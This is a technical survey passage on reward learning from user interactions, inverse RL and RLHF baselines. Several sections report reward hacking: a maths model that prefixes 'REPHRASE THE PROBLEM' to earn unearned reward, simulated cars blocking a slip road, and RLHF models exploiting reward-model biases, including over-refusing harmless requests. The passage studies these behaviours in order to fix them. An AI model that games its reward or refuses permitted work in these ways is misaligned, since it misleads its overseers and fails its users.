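Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no decoded reward. They show a language model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the previous answer. Training then makes the words whose probability fell less likely. They used 14,000 real conversations, a more realistic test than the simulated bookings. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more there, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The method works only because the model already understands complaints. It also treats each answer as a separate decision, with the earlier conversation as context, so it does not identify which early question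 led to a good result ten turns later.

Engineers can already train a model on live users if they supply a way to interpret the users' behaviour. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant whose developers turn interactions with the current model into reward signals and can release an updated version every five hours. Cursor prefers real users because simulated ones introduce modelling errors, a concern that also applies to the booking experiment.

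## Where else does comparison with a weaker policy prevent degenerate solutions?

Researchers in other branches of machine learning encountered the problem of trivial rewards before interaction-grounded learning existed, and several of their solutions also use comparison with a weaker policy. The effect of the comparison depends on what the learner can choose.

| Problem | What the learner receives | What it chooses | How a trivial reward fares without a comparison |
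|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | An expert's behaviour | A reward function | It ties with the true reward |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Feedback of unknown meaning | A reward function and a policy | It wins |
| Training on a fixed reward | The reward function | A policy | The learner can't choose it |

### A reward of zero explains any expert

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert, such as a skilled driver, to find a reward function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell characterised all such functions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). These functions always include a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it makes every policy optimal.

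Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition behind this for rewards that depend only on the state. Let a₁ be the expert's action in state s, and let V(s′) be the total future reward from state s′ if the expert's policy continues from there. The expert is optimal if and only if

E[V(s′) | s, a₁] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a] for every state s and every action a

In words, the expert's action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. If the reward is zero everywhere, so is V, and both sides are zero. Any other constant reward also makes the two sides equal. A constant reward therefore satisfies the condition for every expert, including one who acts at random.

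To fix this, Ng and Russell choose, from the rewards that satisfy the condition, one that puts the expert as far ahead of the alternatives as possible. Slides from Brown University (2024) maximise the left side of the condition minus the right side, summed over all states and all other actions. They also limit the size of the rewards, for the same reason that a decoder's outputs need a limit.

In a one-step example, a robot can go to the kitchen, the hall or the cellar, and the expert always goes to the kitchen. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

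| Reward for kitchen / hall / cellar | Is the expert optimal? | Expert's lead over the two alternatives, added up | Expert's lead over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0 | Yes, like every policy | 0 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | Yes, like every policy | 0 | 0 |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | Yes, tied with going to the hall | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | Yes, and no other policy is | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 1 / 1 | No | −2 | −0.67 |

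The last two columns always differ by a factor of three, the number of actions. So in a one-step problem, adding up the expert's leads over all the alternatives amounts to comparing the expert with random choice.

In the last row, a reward that labels success as failure gets a negative score because the expert's behaviour is fixed, so the learner can't pair the reversed reward with a policy that seeks failure. Interaction-grounded learning has no expert, so it needs outside knowledge about the reference policy to exclude the reversed solution. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designers supply the outside knowledge by labelling the recorded behaviour as expert.

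Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes as a way to favour simpler, smaller rewards. If the penalty is too heavy, the trivial all-zero reward becomes the best solution again. Doubling every reward doubles both the margin and the penalty, so whether the score is positive depends only on the ratio of the margin to the sum of absolute values. In the example, the highest ratio is 2 to 1, from the fourth row. If λ is greater than 2, every non-zero reward therefore gets a negative score, while the all-zero reward scores zero.

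The weaker policy can change during training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) describes a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, in which the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the behaviour. The learner starts with a random policy and finds the weights that give the expert the largest lead in reward over it. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to a comparison list and looks for new weights that separate the expert from every policy on the list. The policies added to the list improve as the learner does, so the expert becomes harder to separate from them.

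*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su et al., 2020) also addresses degenerate solutions, but without a second policy. It adds a term to the learner's objective that makes the optimal policy unique. The most common such term rewards randomness, so under a constant reward the only optimal policy is to choose actions uniformly at random. A constant reward therefore can't explain an expert who clearly prefers some actions.

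### The gap between an expert and a random policy

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly uses a random policy. Its method works from recorded behaviour alone. It describes each policy by its occupancy d(s, a), which is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of r(s, a) · d(s, a) over all states and actions. Because this sum is linear in the reward r, standard linear-programming software can search over all rewards at once.

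The search works in two stages. First, three constraints define the set of rewards that explain the expert:

- Every reward lies between −1 and 1.
- Each state has a number v(s) that is at least the reward of any action there plus the discounted average of v over the states that follow. These numbers give an upper limit on what any policy can earn.
- The expert's value falls short of that upper limit by at most a small tolerance, ε_g.

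Kim and colleagues prove that the expert is nearly optimal under every reward in the set, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recordings. The set always includes the zero reward, so this guarantee doesn't ensure that the chosen reward is useful.

The second stage picks the reward in the set that maximises the expert's value minus the value of a policy known to be suboptimal. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy for this comparison, because it is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions earn the same. Under the zero reward this difference is zero, so the zero reward is not chosen if any reward in the set gives the expert a higher value than the suboptimal policy.

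The gap is the whole objective in interaction-grounded learning, but here it is used only to select among rewards that already explain the expert, as the constraints require. Without the constraints, selecting by the gap alone could yield a reward under which some third policy easily beats the expert.

The experiments used small random environments with ten states and two actions. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for the first action and 0.9 for the second. The "expert" took the first action only 52% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.952 per step, compared with 0.950 for random choice and 1.000 for the best policy. This is a hard test because the reference policy is almost as good as the expert.

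A one-state version of the task shows why the method can still work. Let D be the difference between the learned rewards of the two actions. The expert falls short of the best policy by 0.48D per step, so the tolerance limits D to ε_g/0.48. The expert's lead over random choice is 0.02D, which is largest when D is positive and as large as the tolerance allows. The learned rewards differ only slightly, but they rank the two actions correctly, so a learner that maximises them will take the better action every time and can surpass the expert. The limiting factor is data, since it takes about 2,500 observed choices, or 125 recordings of 20 steps, for a difference of 0.02 to reach twice its standard error.

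Across 200 repetitions for each amount of data, the method generally came closer to the truly optimal behaviour than an existing maximum-likelihood method. A tighter tolerance helped. The results don't show how much the gap contributed, because both versions that learned only from recorded behaviour maximised it.

Conflicting human judgements can also produce a zero reward. If people sometimes prefer the first of two recordings and sometimes the second, a reward that rates them equally has the smallest worst-case error. Kim and colleagues allow some error for this reason, and suggest requiring a strict difference when people can say how much better one recording is. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a similar rule for language models, in which the preferred answer's reward must exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed margin, such as 1. The number is arbitrary because the rewards can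 be scaled to match it, but a reward of zero can never meet it.

### Learning from failed attempts

Recordings of failure can show which mistakes to avoid, whereas a random policy shows only aimless behaviour. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers "trap states", from which the learner can no longer reach its goal. For example, a robot arm might push an object off the table. The environment gives no penalty for this, and successful recordings never show it.

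Their method begins with successful recordings and repeats the following steps.

1. It gives each recorded state a target reward, +w(t) if the attempt succeeded and −w(t) if it failed. The weight w(t) rises from 0 at the start of an attempt to 1 at the end.
2. It fits a neural network to these targets by minimising the squared error.
3. It trains a policy on the network's rewards.
4. It runs the policy and adds the new attempts, including the failures, to the data.

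No constant reward can fit targets of both signs. If a state occurs at the same time t in n₊ successful and n₋ failed attempts, the value with the smallest squared error is

w(t) × (n₊ − n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

States that are equally common in both therefore get a reward of zero. But the reward also depends on the mix of successful and failed attempts. If nine attempts in ten fail, a corridor that every attempt passes through gets a reward of −0.8 times its weight, even though it has no effect on the outcome.

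The weights are meant to limit this problem by making early states count for little. They come from a model in which the chance of entering a trap or reaching the goal grows exponentially with time, at a rate α set by the designers:

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, where f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1)

and T is the length of the attempt. The choice of α matters a great deal. With 100 steps and α = 0.2, the weight is 0.002 at step 50 and 0.77 at step 80. With α = 0.05, it is already 0.98 at step 50, so half the states in a failed attempt would get nearly the full blame.

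Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. In a maze with traps, its average return was 253, and the next best method's was 196. In a harder maze, the figures were 201 and 114. The learned policy also took shortcuts that none of the 35 successful recordings contained. On two of the easier tasks, the best existing method did about as well. Contrasting successes with failures helps, but it isn't the only source of the improvement. When the researchers removed either the successes or the failures from the data, learning was slower and the final results were slightly worse, but still better than with no recordings.

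This method needs to know which attempts succeeded. For tasks with no clear success or failure, Li and colleagues propose grouping the attempts by total reward, which assumes that someone can measure it. An interaction-grounded learner would have to discover the groups for itself.

### Reconstructing the reward behind a language model

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. Outsiders rarely see the reward model, and the language model may have learned to exploit its errors, for instance by writing longer answers because they score higher.

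Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover the hidden reward by comparing the trained model with its baseline, the same model before RLHF. They assume that training raised the probability of each response τ to a prompt x according to its reward:

π_E(τ | x) = π₀(τ | x) · exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_E is the trained model, π₀ is the baseline, β sets how strongly training held the model near the baseline, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

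R(x, τ)/β = log[π_E(τ | x) / π₀(τ | x)] + log Z(x)

A response therefore has a high reward if training made it much more likely. Calculating Z(x) would require summing over every possible response, so Beigi and colleagues instead train a separate network to identify which response came from the trained model. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the baseline. The network scores each response, and the softmax function turns the five scores into probabilities that each response is the trained model's. As the network gets better at this task, its scores approach the log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.

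A constant reward isn't optimal here, because it gives each of the five responses a probability of one fifth, and any score that reflects a real difference between the two models can do better. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt has no effect, because the softmax function cancels it.

To test the method, the researchers trained a fairly small model, Llama-2-7B, with five known reward models and then tried to recover those rewards. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction claims at least 0.89 in every case. They also retrained the baseline with the recovered reward to see whether it would resemble the original trained model. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, and a win rate of 50% means it preferred neither.

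| How the copy learned | Average true reward | Win rate against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (baseline) | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reward recovered by contrast (IR³) | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| The trained model itself | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the copy to prefer the trained model's responses to the baseline's, without a separate reward network. It recovered 99% of the improvement in true reward, and IR³, which also uses the baseline's responses, recovered 94%. Imitation, which uses only the trained model's responses, recovered 68%. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that knowing what the model stopped doing is useful. IR³ has the advantage of producing a separate reward that researchers can analyse.

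Beigi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each score into contributions from a small number of features. They look for features that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of responses known to exploit the reward. For a model with a bias towards length, they found 22, including ones for needless caveats and repetition. The total contribution of such features identified exploitative responses far better than the reward model's score did. It ranked a random exploitative response above a random ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the score.

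Retraining the model with a penalty on these features reduced its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased its refusals of harmful ones, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

The contrast recovers what training rewarded, as intended, but that may not be what people wanted, so someone still has to decide which features are bad. Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 examples of each kind of exploitation, so the method is less suited to finding kinds that nobody has noticed. It also misses any habit the baseline already had. If both models flatter users equally often, flattery doesn't help the network tell them apart and gets no reward.

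### When the reward is already fixed

In ordinary RLHF, training the language model doesn't change the reward model, so it can't make the reward trivial. With the reward model fixed, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, as it does with a fixed decoder, but it can make training much steadier. Suppose a model gives answers A and B with equal probability, and their rewards are 11 and 10. The standard update changes the model's preference for A by half the reward, so it raises the preference by 5.5 if the model gave A and lowers it by 5 if the model gave B.

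| Rewards for A / B | Change after giving A | Change after giving B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 / 10 | +5.50 | −5.00 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 / −0.5 (after subtracting 10.5) | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The average update is the same with or without the baseline, but without it each update mostly reflects which answer the model happened to give, so the small advantage of A shows only after many samples.

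Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sampled several answers to each prompt from the model before reinforcement learning. They used the average reward of these answers as a baseline, which they subtracted from the reward of each new answer to that prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, their method won more often than ordinary RLHF on all four test sets, by 7 to 27 percentage points, although 49% to 69% of the comparisons were ties.

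Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the improvement, but the formula as printed can't be right. If the policy is identical to the baseline model, the expected difference in reward must be zero. Yet if both are right 80% of the time and the reward model is perfect, the formula gives 0.19. When the reward model's errors depend only on whether an answer is good, the correct expression for one prompt is

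(1 − c₀ − c₁) × (p − p_base)

where c₀ is the chance that the reward model accepts a bad answer, c₁ is the chance that it rejects a good one, and p and p_base are the true success rates of the policy and the baseline. This is the factorised objective again, but with a decoder that the learner can't alter.

The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, so the improvement must come from the training process. Steadier updates are one likely cause. Another may be that the software divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose average rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, and rewards for answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then about 2.2, and subtracting each prompt's average reduces it to 1. After scaling, the difference between a good and a bad answer is more than twice as large, which weakens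 any penalty that isn't scaled in the same way.

A baseline from the original model also becomes outdated as the policy improves. If the original averages a reward of 2 and the policy now averages 5, most answers again get a positive score, including some that are below the policy's current average. The training method that Gupta and Joshi analysed avoids this by using the group average, which rises as the model improves.

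### Rewarding a step for the progress it makes

A baseline can determine whether training works, even when in theory it should make no difference. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained language models on mathematics problems and scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer. They scored a step by estimating how likely a second model, the prover, was to reach the right answer if it took over from that point.

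The first version rewarded each step with the prover's chance of solving the problem after that step. The model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover that solves a problem 90% of the time will still do so after the problem is restated, so the restatement received a reward of 0.9 without making any progress. In one printed example, the model then added five consecutive integers correctly, but in another it evaluated a simple expression as −2 when the answer was −12.

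The remedy was to reward progress, meaning the prover's chance of success after the step minus its chance before. Restating the problem then gets a reward of zero, and a step that raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95 gets a reward of 0.05.

The chance before the step depends only on the current state, so it acts as a baseline for every step the model might take next. Setlur and colleagues prove that such a baseline cancels if each update accounts for all possible steps, but in practice the model tries only a few. A restatement that earns 0.9 becomes more likely each time the model tries it, and better steps become too rare for the model to discover. If the reward is progress instead, trying the restatement does not make it more likely.

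This comparison is between two moments in one solution, and the weaker policy is used to measure the difference between them. That policy must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model being trained would succeed 20% of the time after a good step and 5% after a bad one. The prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

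| Attempts K | Prover's success after the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the experiments, provers with four attempts worked best for searching among possible solutions. When Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, the smaller model was the better prover for training both. Rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over rewarding only the final answer, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. A weak policy can help train a stronger one, provided the weak policy's chances of success change when the stronger one takes a useful step.

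### A policy to beat and a policy to stay near

RLHF usually involves another reference policy, which has the opposite role. The training objective includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. This reference policy should be good, because the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it in case the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar answers. Shen and colleagues use the same original model as both the reference for the penalty and the baseline for comparing rewards, so the trained policy has to get a higher reward than the original model without moving too far from it.

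A KL penalty can't replace subtraction when the learner chooses its own reward. In the digit task, a learner could pair the decoder that always outputs 1 with the reference policy. The decoded value is 1 and the divergence is zero, so the pair gets the highest possible score, 1. A perfect policy with a correct decoder also has a decoded value of 1, but its divergence from the reference policy, which guesses at random, is log 10, or about 2.3. With β = 0.1, this pair scores 0.77.

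The two uses also fail with opposite kinds of reference. A penalty for moving away from a random policy pulls the learner towards random behaviour, while subtracting the score of an excellent policy leaves almost no margin, even with a good decoder.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies tasks where no good reference policy is available. In one task, a designer rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic on a motorway, and the cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join. The method starts with the designer's reward and repeats three steps.

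1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It asks people to choose between recordings of that policy and recordings of a reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human drivers.
3. It fits a correction to the reward so that the reward agrees with the choices.

The method keeps the correction close to zero where the designer's reward already matches people's preferences. Where they differ, it tends to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour, because raising that of the preferred one might reward the reference policy's own mistakes. Comparison with the reference exposes the blocked slip road, and people's choices determine which behaviour is better. The designers therefore don't need to know beforehand that the reference is poor.

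The researchers tested the method on traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a simple gardening game. By the end of training, it matched or beat every alternative, including methods that penalised the policy for departing from the same reference. This remained true with a randomly initialised reference. The tests used simulated people who chose according to the true reward, with some noise, and the main results average only three runs.

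Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference. The proof assumes that choices are noiseless and depend on how far each recording falls short of optimal behaviour. If the reference is random, the proof guarantees only that the final policy is no worse than random.
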